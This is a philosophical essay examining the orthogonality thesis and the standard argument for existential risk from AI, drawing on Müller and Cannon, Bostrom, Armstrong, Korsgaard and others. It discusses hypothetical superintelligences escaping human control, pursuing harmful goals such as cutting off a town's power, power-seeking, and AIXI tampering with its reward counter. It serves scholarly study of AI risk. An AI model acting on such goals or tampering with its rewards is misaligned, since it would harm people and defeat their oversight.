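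Müller said on LessWrong that an AI would need a fairly high degree of generality to pose an existential risk, and that this much generality would rule out orthogonality. But the paper describes a continuum from strictly instrumental intelligence, through kinds that allow some widening of the frame, to unlimited consideration of goals. It leaves open whether engineers could build an intermediate kind. The risk argument needs only a machine far enough along this continuum to threaten humanity, but not so far that it would give up a bad goal.

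### Exchanges about the form of the argument

On LessWrong, one reader objected to the paper's claim that a superintelligence would be out of control, because most people who worry about AI say only that it could be. Müller, writing as VCM, called the point important. He confirmed that the claim meant "definitely out of human control", but conceded that the argument might not require this.

The change makes the first premise much easier to defend. Risk is a matter of probability, so the conclusion still follows if an AI merely has a realistic chance of escaping control. A critic can no longer refute the premise by showing only that people might manage to control a purely instrumental AI. The critic now has to show that such an AI would have no realistic chance of escape, and the fact that present chess programs stay on the chessboard is not enough to show that.

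Müller also offered the readers a more formal version of the argument:

1. If there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent AI that is out of human control and can have any goals, then there is an existential risk from AI.
2. There is a realistic prospect of such an AI.
3. Therefore, there is an existential risk from AI.

This version adds a step that the paper's version leaves out, which is that a machine that is out of control and could have any goal is a risk for humanity. It is also valid, since it has the form "If A, then B; A; therefore B". The dispute is now about whether the second premise is true. Müller doubts it because getting out of control requires a wide frame, whereas being able to have any goal, as he reads it, excludes reflection on goals. He suspects that the premise is true only if "intelligent" is used with two meanings.

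In this form, however, a defender of the argument has to show that a single machine could have two properties: the ability to overpower humanity and a goal that would lead it to do so. She doesn't have to decide what intelligence is.

The risk argument requires only that a superintelligence could have bad goals, not that it could have any goal whatsoever. As Dung observes, the orthogonality thesis may be a stronger claim than the argument requires. Suppose that reflection led every superintelligence to give up making paperclips and pursue knowledge at all costs. The orthogonality thesis would then be false of general intelligence, but people who got in the way of a superintelligence's experiments would be no safer.

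One reader asked Müller and Cannon to explain why AI poses no existential risk. Müller answered, "We do not say that there is no XRisk". He said they had looked for the strongest argument in the literature, found it inadequate and could not repair it. The paper also allows that the standard argument may be sound, or that someone may find a better one.

### The chain of claims behind the dilemma

To show that the standard argument is incomplete, it is enough to point out that nobody has properly defended one of its steps. The dilemma goes further, because it implies that any AI able to threaten humanity would be reflective enough to become moral. That takes five claims:

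1. An AI can threaten humanity's existence only if it has a wide view of the world.
2. An AI with such a wide view will come to think about its own final goals.
3. Thinking about its final goals will lead it to revise them.
4. Its revisions will lead it towards morality.
5. It will act on the goals it ends up with.

Müller and Cannon don't set out this list, and they argue mainly for the first two claims. But the dilemma needs all five, so if any one is false, it doesn't defeat the risk argument. For example, if a narrow AI could be deadly, the later claims would not matter. If an AI could take a wide view without thinking about its final goal, it could be dangerous even if reflection always led to morality. Showing that one of the claims is false would not prove the risk argument sound, since someone would still have to show that the AI in question is a realistic prospect.

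A supporter of the dilemma might say that each claim is only likely to hold. If, for illustration, each claim held in 80% of the cases in which the earlier ones did, all five would hold in only about 33% of cases, and the other two-thirds of the AIs able to threaten humanity would still be dangerous.

The paper gives very little support for the claim that revision leads towards morality. Müller asked on LessWrong whether an AI's reflection would resemble human reflection on morality, and said elsewhere in the discussion that one might say the paper assumes the results of such reflection are "not random". But results that aren't random need not be good. A machine could conclude every time, and for the same reasons, that people are a waste of matter. The paper even says there are some arguments for thinking human extinction ethically best, though it doesn't advocate that view and suggests that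 such an end might not involve harming anyone. An AI that accepted those arguments would satisfy all five claims and might still bring about human extinction.

An agent may also think about a goal without revising it. Readers objected that people who seem to change their goals are often changing only instrumental ones. Someone who learns how fattening chocolate is, for example, may give it up because she cares more about being thin. Müller, again as VCM, conceded that "we have no theory of goals here" and that an agent may need some immovable goal by which to judge the rest. For a paperclip maximizer, that goal would presumably be making paperclips. Dung accepts that a superintelligence could probably reconsider its final goal, but argues that it might have no motive to change it, since the change would normally mean fewer paperclips.

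## The reply that a dangerous AI need only be good at reaching its goals

Müller and Cannon doubt that a machine could be capable enough to overpower humanity and still never question its goals. Bostrom and Armstrong disagree, arguing that almost any goal could guide a highly capable machine, so we can't infer from a machine's capability that its goals are good.

### Intelligence and rationality

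Bostrom states the orthogonality thesis in terms of intelligence rather than rationality because some philosophers may call a person irrational for what he wants, even if he is very good at getting it. Bostrom wants a word for the skill alone, since he is trying to work out what different kinds of systems would do. A machine that predicts and plans extremely well could have large effects on the world whether or not its goal is reasonable.

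Bostrom takes an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man with "Future-Tuesday-Indifference". This man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone. But when he plans ahead, he always prefers great suffering on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thinks this is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that and claims only that the man need not be unintelligent.

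Suppose the man needs an operation, and the hospital offers him Wednesday with an anaesthetic or Tuesday without one. He books Tuesday, because he would be a little sore after the Wednesday operation. He knows exactly how much Tuesday will hurt and that he will want to run away that morning, so he pays a large deposit that he would lose by cancelling. His plan is a good way to get what he wants at the time he makes it. He would be a bad planner if he wanted as little pain as possible over his whole life and forgot to count the pain he feels on Tuesdays.

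John Danaher (2012), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality*, calls this defence a "dubious definitional game". He thinks Bostrom dismisses "thick" theories of rationality too quickly, meaning theories on which a rational agent could not keep certain desires. Danaher suggests that if Parfit's example works, it works because someone very skilled at prediction and planning could not stay indifferent to his future Tuesdays. The indifference might clash with his other desires, or with his belief that he will still exist on Tuesday. In that case, anyone with the skill would also be rational in the thicker sense, whatever we called the skill.

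Danaher is right that a definition can't show that one thing can exist without another. But his suggestion doesn't extend easily to the paperclip maximizer. The man's attitude to Tuesday's pain changes when Tuesday arrives, so on Monday he spends money to frustrate what he will want the next day, and a good planner might well object to the waste. The paperclip maximizer values a paperclip equally every day, and it has no other desire that could conflict with this one. Anyone who thinks that excellent planning would rule out its goal needs a reason other than inconsistency.

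Danaher was milder when he returned to the subject in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014). He compared Bostrom's usage to that of economists, who would call someone rational even if his great desire is to count blades of grass, as long as he ranks his preferences consistently and acts on the ranking.

An AI is equally dangerous whether or not we call it "intelligent". In *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum's wiki, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines an agent that can build Dyson spheres, vast structures that capture the energy of a star. If philosophers defined "intelligent" to exclude this agent, it would be no less powerful.

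### If Hume is wrong about motivation

Someone might object that a very intelligent machine would learn that killing people is wrong, and that this belief would stop it. Hume's theory that beliefs alone never move anyone to act would answer this objection. But many philosophers reject that theory, so Bostrom describes three ways the orthogonality thesis might be true without it.

The machine might have a standing desire strong enough to override whatever its moral beliefs move it to do. It might be slightly reluctant to demolish a hospital for the steel but still demolish it. Danaher doubts this, because he thinks a moral belief would supply a decisive reason and so a very strong motive. That may be true of some agents, but people often do things they believe they have decisive reason not to do.

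A highly intelligent machine might also lack the motivating beliefs altogether. A paperclip maximizer needs true beliefs about the price of steel, but perhaps not about whether it is wrong to harm people. Danaher at first replied that skill at finding ways to reach goals must include skill at forming accurate beliefs. By 2014 he found Bostrom's point harder to dismiss. He compared it to the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's argument that natural selection favours whatever helps genes survive, which need not be true belief. The machine would certainly have to know a lot about what people believe to be wrong to predict their behaviour, but it could know this without sharing their beliefs, as an atheist can know a religion's dietary rules.

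Finally, Bostrom suggests that a machine might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire, in which case a theory about how beliefs motivate would not apply to it. He adds that this would help if people could make such a system pursue any given goal. Danaher's objection that this does little more than restate the thesis seems right.

Bostrom's largest concession to his opponents is to suppose that there are objective moral facts and that anyone who fully understood them would be moved to act on them. The thesis could still be true, he says, if an agent could have perfect instrumental rationality while lacking some other faculty that full rationality, or a full understanding of morality, requires. A colour-blind engineer can design traffic lights as well as anyone if she has an instrument that distinguishes red from green. Similarly, a machine might accurately predict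 what people will call wrong without having whatever makes wrongness matter to them. Kant's calculating being, who never suspects that there is a moral law, would be such an agent.

Bostrom doesn't show that an agent could lack the faculty and still plan very well. But his suggestion makes it clearer that a Kantian has to prove that lacking the faculty would make a machine plan too badly to threaten humanity. Showing that every fully rational agent would be moral is not enough, since the machine may not be fully rational.

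### The same predictions in the service of different goals

Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, thinks that even "intelligence" has too many connotations. He would prefer "efficiency", meaning the ability to solve problems effectively with limited knowledge and resources, but he keeps the familiar word and uses it in this sense. An agent then counts as intelligent if it can achieve its goals in general situations, however it does so. This ability is much broader than a chess program's skill. Armstrong's superhuman AI would be better than any person at doing research, writing successful novels and running companies.

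He says the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. Like Bostrom, he makes an exception for an agent that wants to be stupid, and he adds that an agent that needed twenty years to check what its goal was could not function. He therefore defends the restricted thesis that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not too complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

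The thesis is easiest to see in a machine that keeps its goal separate from its knowledge. Suppose such a machine runs a paperclip factory in a town of 10,000 households that all depend on one power station. For each of three plans, it uses its model of the world to predict *c*, the number of paperclips in millions, and *h*, the number of households that will still have electricity, in thousands. It then ranks the plans by a utility function. The first function below counts only paperclips, and the second also values each thousand households with electricity as much as five million paperclips.

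| Plan | Predicted *c* | Predicted *h* | Utility if $U_1 = c$ | Utility if $U_2 = c + 5h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use only spare electricity | 2 | 10 | 2 | 52 |
| Take one district's electricity | 5 | 9 | 5 | 50 |
| Take the whole town's electricity | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

With the first function, the machine cuts off the whole town. With the second, it ranks the plans in the opposite order and uses only spare electricity. Its predictions are the same in both cases. Even the machine that counts only paperclips would have to predict the blackout, because 10,000 households without electricity would try to find out why.

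Yudkowsky makes the same point by imagining aliens who offer people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip they make. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of paperclips, since how many paperclips a policy would produce is a purely factual question. If people could answer it for money, he argues, there could be an agent that answers it because it wants paperclips.

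Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the thesis, that such an agent exists among all possible designs, from a strong form, that it need not be especially complicated or defective. He says the strong form would be false if the agent could keep wanting paperclips only because a defect kept it from seeing how pointless they are, and that defect also limited its intelligence. Müller and Cannon suspect something close to this. The table can't settle the matter, because it is based on the assumption that the machine will keep using whichever function it has.

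It also assumes that the machine has a separate utility function. Armstrong accepts that the thesis is trivially true of a machine programmed with one, since its designers could replace that function with another. But neural networks, evolved programs and people don't have a part that could be swapped so neatly. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden", because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. If machines learn in a similar way, a machine that had never needed paperclips might know very little about making them. This would make goals harder to exchange in practice, though less so for a machine with a broad knowledge of the world, much of which would be useful for almost any goal.

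### Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned their definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
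- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that have computable probabilities and never pay out more than 1 in total reward.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference machine.
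- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's score, which Legg and Hutter call its universal intelligence.

The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simpler environments more weight. Each extra bit in an environment's shortest description halves its weight, so a 10-bit environment counts four times as much as a 12-bit one. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to favour agents that prefer simple explanations when several fit the evidence. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment.

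In this formula the reward comes from the environment, so the goal can change while the agent stays the same. Legg and Hutter give the example of a game in which the environment tosses two coins and rewards the agent for guessing the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the agent does best by always guessing one. If the environment instead rewarded wrong guesses, the same agent would do best by learning to guess zero or two, since each is wrong three times out of four. Legg and Hutter chose this arrangement because an agent with a built-in goal would be limited to that goal.

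So the measure doesn't describe an agent with one fixed goal, such as making paperclips. An agent with only that goal would ignore a reward for making staples unless the reward helped it make paperclips. It could therefore score badly in many environments while being extremely good at pursuing its goal. A high score shows that a single method of learning and planning can serve many different goals, which supports the orthogonality thesis less directly.

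### Armstrong's argument from AIXI

AIXI, the ideal reward-maximizing agent that Müller and Cannon cite, considers every program that might be producing its observations and eliminates those inconsistent with them, as Hutter explains in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012). It then takes the action with the highest expected total future reward, averaged over the remaining programs.

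Armstrong argues that any measurable goal can be turned into a reward signal, and that AIXI would pursue whatever signal it received. He calls AIXI the "theoretically best agent there is" among agents that maximize reward. So, at least in theory, there is a supremely capable agent to pursue every measurable goal.

No computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong next imagines an agent like AIXI, with some goal G, designing an AI that could exist in our universe and would achieve G. Because the agent is vastly intelligent, it would make that AI as good at achieving G as possible. Armstrong thinks it doesn't matter that the designer is impossible in practice, because he is asking only whether the AI it designs could exist.

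One problem is that AIXI pursues the reward signal rather than what the signal measures. Yudkowsky points out that AIXI-tl, a version with limited computing power, can pursue only goals defined as functions of its sensory data. If someone connected such an agent to a paperclip counter, it would try to maximize the reading, and tampering with the counter might be easier than making paperclips.

AIXI is also the best agent only relative to a choice of reference machine. Bill Hibbard notes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that AIXI gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure if both use the same reference machine. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter construct a reference machine that makes AIXI almost certain it will never receive reward again if it departs from some arbitrary policy. AIXI then follows that policy as long as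 it expects a little reward from doing so, and never discovers that this belief is false. Its score can be close to the minimum on a measure that uses a different machine.

This result damages AIXI as a standard of intelligence more than Armstrong's conclusion, since a bad reference machine would handicap AIXI whether it was rewarded for paperclips or for human welfare. The step from AIXI to a real machine is weaker. Even a brilliant designer can only choose among physically possible AIs, and the thought experiment assumes that Müller and Cannon are wrong about which AIs are possible. If great capability brings reflection, and reflection leads to better goals, as they argue, then the best AI the designer could build to serve a bad goal might not be very capable.

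### The Oracle joined to a human-level agent

Armstrong says that his arguments make the restricted thesis more likely for AIs that people could build, but don't prove it. He therefore sets out to prove a still weaker thesis, that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's final goals.

He begins with AIs of roughly human ability. Human goals range from those of saints to those of serial killers, and he thinks anyone who could program a human-level AI could give it any goal a human has ever had. To argue that an AI could also have stranger goals, he imagines a person working at gunpoint. Such a person may put great effort into almost any task, and the gun doesn't change the person's intelligence. A designer could build both roles into a single AI. One part would be a human-level planner whose main goal was to survive, and the other a simple component that measured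 progress towards some goal and threatened to erase the planner.

Armstrong's most interesting argument about superhuman AIs uses an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. Suppose someone connects an Oracle to a human-level AI whose goal is to make paperclips. The human-level AI is considering whether to buy a steelworks, bribe an official or cut off a town's electricity. It can't predict the consequences well, so it asks the Oracle and takes whichever action will produce the most paperclips. Armstrong concludes that the two together are a superintelligent AI with the goal of making paperclips. The same would be true of any other goal, so he thinks that anyone who rejects the orthogonality thesis must hold that Oracles are impossible to build.

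This construction is a difficult case for the Kantian challenge because one part of the system makes superhuman predictions and another part chooses the actions. The part that chooses can think about its goal only about as well as an average person, and some people think about a terrible goal and keep it. Even if superhuman reflection always led to morality, the part that chooses might never be capable of such reflection.

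Müller and Cannon could reply that a system able to answer any question about the world would itself be a general intelligence, and might think about what its answers were for and refuse to give them. Armstrong answers that every superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its actions in order to choose between them. If Oracles were impossible, only agents with certain goals would have this ability, and they would lose it if their goals changed, which would be very strange. But an Oracle could keep its ability to predict and still refuse to answer. The construction therefore needs a superintelligent predictor that will keep answering whatever its answers are for, and Armstrong doesn't show that people could build one.

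### What a believer in convergence must accept

Armstrong considers two ways in which the orthogonality thesis might fail for superintelligences designed by people. One is incompleteness, meaning that there are large categories of goals that none of them could have. The other is convergence, meaning that they would all have one of a small set of goals, smaller than the range of goals that people have now. He says that a believer in convergence must accept all of the following for the vast majority of goals G:

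- A superintelligence with goal G could exist.
- There could also be someone with goal G who is able to build a superintelligence.
- Any attempt by that person to build a superintelligence with goal G would fail, and the machine would end up with some other goal.
- This would happen even if the person expected it and tried to prevent it.
- An agent with goal G that made itself more intelligent in stages would be unable to keep G.

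Armstrong thinks this makes convergence very unlikely. Designers with an immoral goal would use every trick they knew to stop their AI from caring about morality. He also asks why their failures should all lead to the same few goals, when mistakes and accidents could just as easily produce many different ones. He suspects that convergence is appealing partly because of how it is worded. It sounds plausible that all "rational beings" would follow the same morality, but ridiculous that all "superefficient algorithms" would accomplish the same task.

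The list is persuasive against someone who expects machines to become more moral as they become more intelligent, but a Kantian can reject the first item. Kornai, whom Armstrong names as an opponent, compares a machine that denies people's rights without contradicting itself to one that squares the circle. If the comparison were sound, it would be no surprise that even determined designers failed to build such a machine. But the Kantian would have to prove that it is impossible, and the proof would also have to cover the Oracle joined to a human-level agent.

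### Possibility and probability

Yudkowsky points out that the orthogonality thesis is only about which agents are possible, so it implies nothing about which ones researchers would want to build. Armstrong thinks it matters to designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence will not guarantee good goals.

Some critics treat evidence about likelihood as evidence against the orthogonality thesis. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which uses science fiction to test and improve robot behaviour, reports data that appear to challenge "the reality of the orthogonality thesis". According to the paper, the data indicate that systems naturally acquire common sense as they approach general intelligence, which makes the paperclip scenario unlikely. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* calls such scenarios "highly unrealistic". These may be good predictions about the AIs that people will build. Their accuracy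 depends partly on whether training for general ability also teaches moral competence. But a paperclip maximizer might be possible even if nobody ever builds one.

Training a very capable AI doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal. Christian Tarsney argues in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that if agents with most possible goals also tend to seek power, people should not be *extremely* confident before deploying an AI that it won't seek power. His conclusion allows a wide range of probabilities that it will, including quite low ones, so it is a mistake to treat the thesis as evidence that AI will probably be hostile.

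Anyone who defends a high probability has to show that people are likely to give powerful machines bad goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) disputes that this is likely. It accepts that some training errors will occur and escape detection, but argues that a superintelligence would understand morality and instructions well enough that people wouldn't need to give it goals in a crude form it could misread. It also argues that AIs, much like people, will make fewer bad generalizations as they become more capable and meet a wider range of situations. These arguments give good reason to doubt that a superintelligence would misunderstand a request for paperclips, but they are less reassuring about a machine that understands what people want and has a different goal.

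As Dung observed, the risk argument may not need the whole orthogonality thesis. If 99 of every 100 final goals were impossible for a superintelligence, the thesis would be false. But the remaining goals might include calculating the digits of pi, which Bostrom considers as dangerous as making paperclips. To show that capability alone would keep people safe, a critic would have to rule out every harmful goal.

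Danaher thinks the objection from motivating beliefs may well be right. But he is unsure, and because the stakes are so high, he recommends proceeding for now "as if" the orthogonality thesis were true. That seems sensible. Even someone who is 90% sure that every superintelligence would be moral would have good reason to find out a machine's goals before giving it control of a power station. They need not think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, since an AI could lack morality and still be harmless.

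## Whether means-end reasoning already requires reflective agency

Bostrom and Armstrong assume that a machine could be excellent at finding means to its goal without ever judging the goal. A Kantian can object that reasoning about means alone is impossible, because anyone who reasons about how to reach an end already regards the end as worth pursuing. If so, the idea of a machine that reasons about means without judging its goal is incoherent.

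### Korsgaard on taking the means

Most philosophers accept the instrumental principle, which holds that people should take the means to their ends. They disagree mainly about whether practical reason requires anything more, such as prudence or morality. Korsgaard (2008) asks in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* why reason requires people to follow even the instrumental principle.

Suppose a woman needs a painful medical treatment and knows that having it will make her better off over her life as a whole, but she is afraid of the pain and stays at home. Wright (2023) discusses a case like this in *Humanity Compatible*, citing Korsgaard. Wright says that on the economists' model of rational choice, the refusal seems to make sense only as a mistake that better information would correct. A Kantian can say that the woman already has the information and is acting irrationally by giving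 in to her fear.

Korsgaard thinks the Humean view cannot explain how the instrumental principle guides anyone, and the woman's case suggests why. If a person's end is whatever she wants most, then the woman who stayed at home must have wanted most to avoid the pain, and staying at home was a good means to that. As long as her beliefs were true, nothing she did could count as failing to take the means to her end, and a rule that nobody can break gives no guidance.

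Korsgaard also argues that rationalists cannot explain how the principle moves anyone to act. If the principle is just a truth that reason recognizes, the woman might know that she ought to take the means to her health, and that the treatment is the means, and still do nothing to get it. Telling her that she ought to act on what she knows would only add to her knowledge, and she might still not act.

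Korsgaard herself traces the requirement to the agent's autonomy. Someone who wills an end, and doesn't merely want it, commits herself to bringing it about, so she goes against her own commitment if she fails to take the means. But the commitment must have some authority for her. If the woman regarded her decision to get well as one more thing that had happened to her, like a craving, it would give her no better reason to drive to the hospital than her fear gives her to stay away. She must therefore think that she ought to pursue her health, and the instrumental principle can't supply that judgement because it is about an end. *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* concludes that the principle "cannot stand alone". Unless some norms direct people to adopt certain ends, nothing requires them to take the means to the ends they have.

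Rationalists have a good reason to want this conclusion. Finlay (2023) explains in *Against All Reason?* that a Humean traces every "ought" to desires, whereas rationalists think that some express commands of reason. If even the instrumental principle is a command of reason that doesn't depend on desire, there seems to be no principled reason to reject other such commands, which might include morality.

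Finlay doubts that any norm commands people to take the means to their ends. He says that it would have to be reasonable to expect people to comply with such a norm, and possible for them to violate it. *Against All Reason?* considers several interpretations of the norm, including Korsgaard's, and finds none that meets both conditions. For example, if people have an end only when they are already doing what it takes to reach it, nobody can violate the norm. If a passing wish to play the violin counts as an end, people violate the norm all the time, but nobody could reasonably expect them to learn every instrument they have ever wished to play.

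Korsgaard could answer that willing an end is more than wishing for it but less than completing the effort to achieve it. That seems right as a description of people, but it is less clear that willing an end always includes approving of it. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, agrees with her that rational agents have a capacity for choice that goes beyond their beliefs and desires. But he also wants to explain what he calls "cleverness", the effective pursuit of ends that the agent believes to be bad. For example, a man who is sure that he shouldn't be having an affair may still plan it with great care, and be annoyed with himself if he forgets to delete a message.

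A Kantian might insist that the man must see something good in the affair. Perhaps he must, but this is a much weaker requirement than judging the affair worth pursuing all things considered. A paperclip maximizer would also satisfy it more easily, since it ranks outcomes with more paperclips higher.

### Following a norm and producing an effect

Even if Korsgaard is right about the instrumental principle, her argument may show only that a mere optimizer does not follow a norm of reason when it takes the means to its goal. To show that mere optimizers are harmless, the argument would have to establish the stronger conclusion that a system that follows no norms could not steer the world effectively.

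*The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason*, which defends Kant's theory of how reason requires people to take the means to their ends, points out that how to achieve something is a theoretical question, because it is about what is the case. Yudkowsky observed the same about how to make paperclips.

An expected-utility maximizer calculates which available action, $a^*$, has the highest expected utility. The result is a fact about $a^*$, whereas Korsgaard is asking about the norm that an agent who wills the end *ought* to take $a^*$. To act on the result, the machine also needs a mechanism that carries out $a^*$. A programmer can write that mechanism in a line of code, and the program need not represent the norm anywhere.

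Korsgaard's criticism of the rationalists makes this easier to accept. If knowing the norm isn't enough to get the woman out of her house, something else must move her. In people this may be the will, as Kantians think, but in a machine it could be a mechanism that connects the result of a calculation to a motor. Engineers could build that mechanism without giving the machine any knowledge of what it ought to do.

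A thermostat is a simple system that produces an effect without following a norm. It keeps a room at 20°C by switching a boiler on and off. We may say that it should switch the boiler on at 19°C, but that is our standard, not one the thermostat accepts. The example doesn't show much about steering a whole world, because a thermostat controls only one quantity with one fixed response. Even a lamp left beside it may keep the boiler off while the rest of the room gets cold.

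Chess engines are harder for the Kantian to dismiss. An engine may sacrifice its queen to force checkmate six moves later. In a person, that would clearly be accepting a loss for the sake of an end. But the engine doesn't regard checkmate as worth achieving, and fear or laziness can't keep it from playing the winning move. It misses that move only if it has a fault or hasn't searched far enough. By Korsgaard's standard, then, it doesn't follow the instrumental principle, yet it beats people who do. In chess, at least, a system can choose means very well without any norms.

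A Kantian could reply that the norms belong to the programmers, who decided that winning mattered and built the engine accordingly. That may be why the engine's moves count as good. But the same would be true of a paperclip maximizer whose designers wanted paperclips, and it would be just as dangerous as one whose norms were its own.

The "wanton", a being the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described in 1971, falls between machines and reflective people. It has desires but takes no stance on which of them should move it to act. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, he counts animals and children as wantons. The notes illustrate the idea with two drug addicts. One wants not to want the drug, but his craving is too strong. The other is a wanton, who has no desires about his craving and is indifferent to being an addict. According to a course page from Pomona College, Frankfurt thinks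 the wanton's will is not free because it has no higher volition to conform to.

Frankfurt allows that a wanton may reason well about how to get what he wants. The wanton addict could keep a job to pay for the drug, find three dealers in case one is arrested, and learn when the police patrol the street. None of this requires him to ask whether his craving gives him a reason.

A wanton's plans may still suffer because he takes no stance on his desires. According to the MIT notes, he can both want and not want the drug, and he has no preference about which desire wins. Suppose he also wants to emigrate and has saved half the fare. When the craving is strong, he spends the money on the drug, and when it passes, he starts saving again. Someone who identified with the wish to emigrate would have a reason to give the money to a friend for safekeeping. For beings with many conflicting desires, a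 view about which desires should count could make a large practical difference, so the Kantian has a good point here about effectiveness as well as norms.

A superhuman planner with a single utility function would not have the wanton's problem. If it had to choose between buying steel today and opening a mine that would produce much more steel in ten years, its utility function would already rank the outcomes, so it wouldn't need a view about which of its desires it should act on. By Korsgaard's standard, it would no more be following a norm of reason than the chess engine is. Whether it could steer the world as successfully as the engine steers a game depends on what planning on that scale involves, which an argument about what reason requires doesn't show.

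Wright's position shows that a Kantian can deny machines the relevant kind of agency and still take the danger seriously. According to Wright, an autonomous machine may have various "incentives", but it cannot freely choose which of them to act on. It will always act on whichever best satisfies the performance measures its programmers gave it. They can program it to do what is right, but not to freely choose to do so *because* it is right. In Wright's account, this lack of Kantian autonomy does not keep the machine under control. Wright reports Stuart Russell's worry that a highly capable AI might pursue its objectives in ways that "violate our values and outstrip our control", and calls Russell's proposed remedy an important innovation.

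### The shmagency objection and the reply from inescapability

Korsgaard's argument is a form of constitutivism, since it derives norms from what it is to be an agent. David Enoch raised a general objection to this approach in 2006. Ferrero, who defends constitutivism, explains the objection in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (2009) by comparing agency to chess. Someone who wants to play chess has to follow its rules, but the rules don't tell anyone to play, and a person with no interest in the game can ignore them.

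Enoch thinks agency is optional in the same way. He imagines a "shmagent", a being that closely resembles an agent but lacks whatever aim makes something an agent. On Korsgaard's view, that aim is to constitute oneself as a unified agent. If a Kantian objects that the shmagent lacks this aim, it can answer, "Classify my bodily movements and indeed me as you like." It is content to perform "shmactions", which closely resemble actions. To show that it should behave differently, the Kantian would first have to give it a reason to be an agent, and Enoch argues that this reason can't come from the norms of agency.

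David Velleman and Ferrero reply that agency is inescapable. Velleman differs from Korsgaard on what agents aim at, and Ferrero describes him as understanding agency in terms of self-understanding, where she speaks of self-constitution. But like her, he hopes to get from agency towards morality. The philosopher Phil Clark describes Velleman's "Kantian strategy" as explaining first how practical reason can be objective and then how it supports morality. This strategy would be in trouble if people could simply decline to be agents.

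Ferrero gives two reasons why people can't decline agency as they might decline a game of chess. The first is that agency covers every other activity. People who play chess, run a shop or resign from a club are all acting intentionally. The second is that people can't step outside agency to decide whether to take part in it. A chess player can stop playing and ask whether the game is worth her time, but if she asks whether there is any reason to be an agent, she is weighing reasons for action, which is what agents do. Someone can take a sleeping pill and stop being an agent for the night, but taking the pill is itself an action done for a reason.

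According to Ferrero, a shmagent that seriously asked for a reason to be an agent would already be an agent. A being indifferent to reasons could make the same sounds, but it would challenge constitutivism no more than a parrot taught to recite the shmagent's speech.

In *Shmagency Revisited* (2010), Enoch returns to the dispute and objects that the reply defeats an imaginary opponent but leaves the problem unsolved. He imagines a philosopher who writes a paper arguing that writing papers corrupts the mind. She may be inconsistent, but if her argument is good, everyone who writes papers has reason to worry. Enoch also describes himself as a reluctant patriot. He thinks patriotism is unjustified, but flags and anthems still move him. He has tried and failed to stop caring, but that failure doesn't show that he should care.

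Ferrero had already accepted that inescapability does not guarantee that anyone has a reason to be an agent. He claims only that people have to use the standards of agency to settle whether they have such a reason. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* goes further, arguing that the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons even if there were no reason to be an agent. Similarly, a country's laws might bind its residents even if none of them had a good reason to live there.

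The reply from inescapability seems fairly strong against someone who is already reasoning about what to do, because she can't coherently dismiss the standards of practical reasoning while she is using them. But it doesn't settle how much those standards require, and Ferrero notes that some critics think the nature of agency is too thin to yield substantive norms. He defends inescapability for agency in a broad sense, the capacity to respond to reasons and to ask for and give them, whereas Korsgaard needs an agent that treats its own choices as a source of value. If constitutivists use the broad sense to argue that nobody can avoid agency, and Korsgaard's sense to derive morality from it, they equivocate on "agency" much as Müller and Cannon think the risk argument equivocates on "intelligence".

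### Building a system that is not an agent

For the risk argument, the relevant question is whether a designer could build a machine that does what agents do without being an agent, not whether she has a reason to be an agent herself. The inescapability of agency doesn't rule out such a machine, because it concerns what someone can coherently ask once she is already reasoning about what to do.

Ferrero says that agency is "ontologically optional", meaning that nothing has to exist as an agent. Even human beings, considered as animals, are not necessarily rational agents. He accepts that there could be beings completely indifferent to the standards of agency, including wantons, but says they don't threaten constitutivism because they can't raise philosophical challenges to it. That is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it doesn't settle whether such a being could take over a steelworks,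 since doing so wouldn't require raising philosophical challenges.

Ferrero makes one claim that would help the Kantian. He sees no reason to expect shmagents, who are truly indifferent to the standards of agency, to behave like agents except by coincidence, and he thinks they would appear to do so for long stretches only in extraordinary circumstances. He compares Enoch's idea to an old joke in which someone explains the telegraph as a very long dog that wags its tail in Springfield when you pat its head in Boston, then says that radio works the same way, "but without the dog". If agency holds people's conduct together, we can't assume the conduct would stay the same without it.

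This is a good criticism of a thought experiment that stipulates the resemblance. It is less effective against a designer, who can produce the resemblance on purpose. She can test many versions of a machine and keep only those whose actions bring about the results she wants. If one of them managed a factory as well as a person does, that would be no coincidence, even if the machine had no commitment to any norm, because she selected it for its results.

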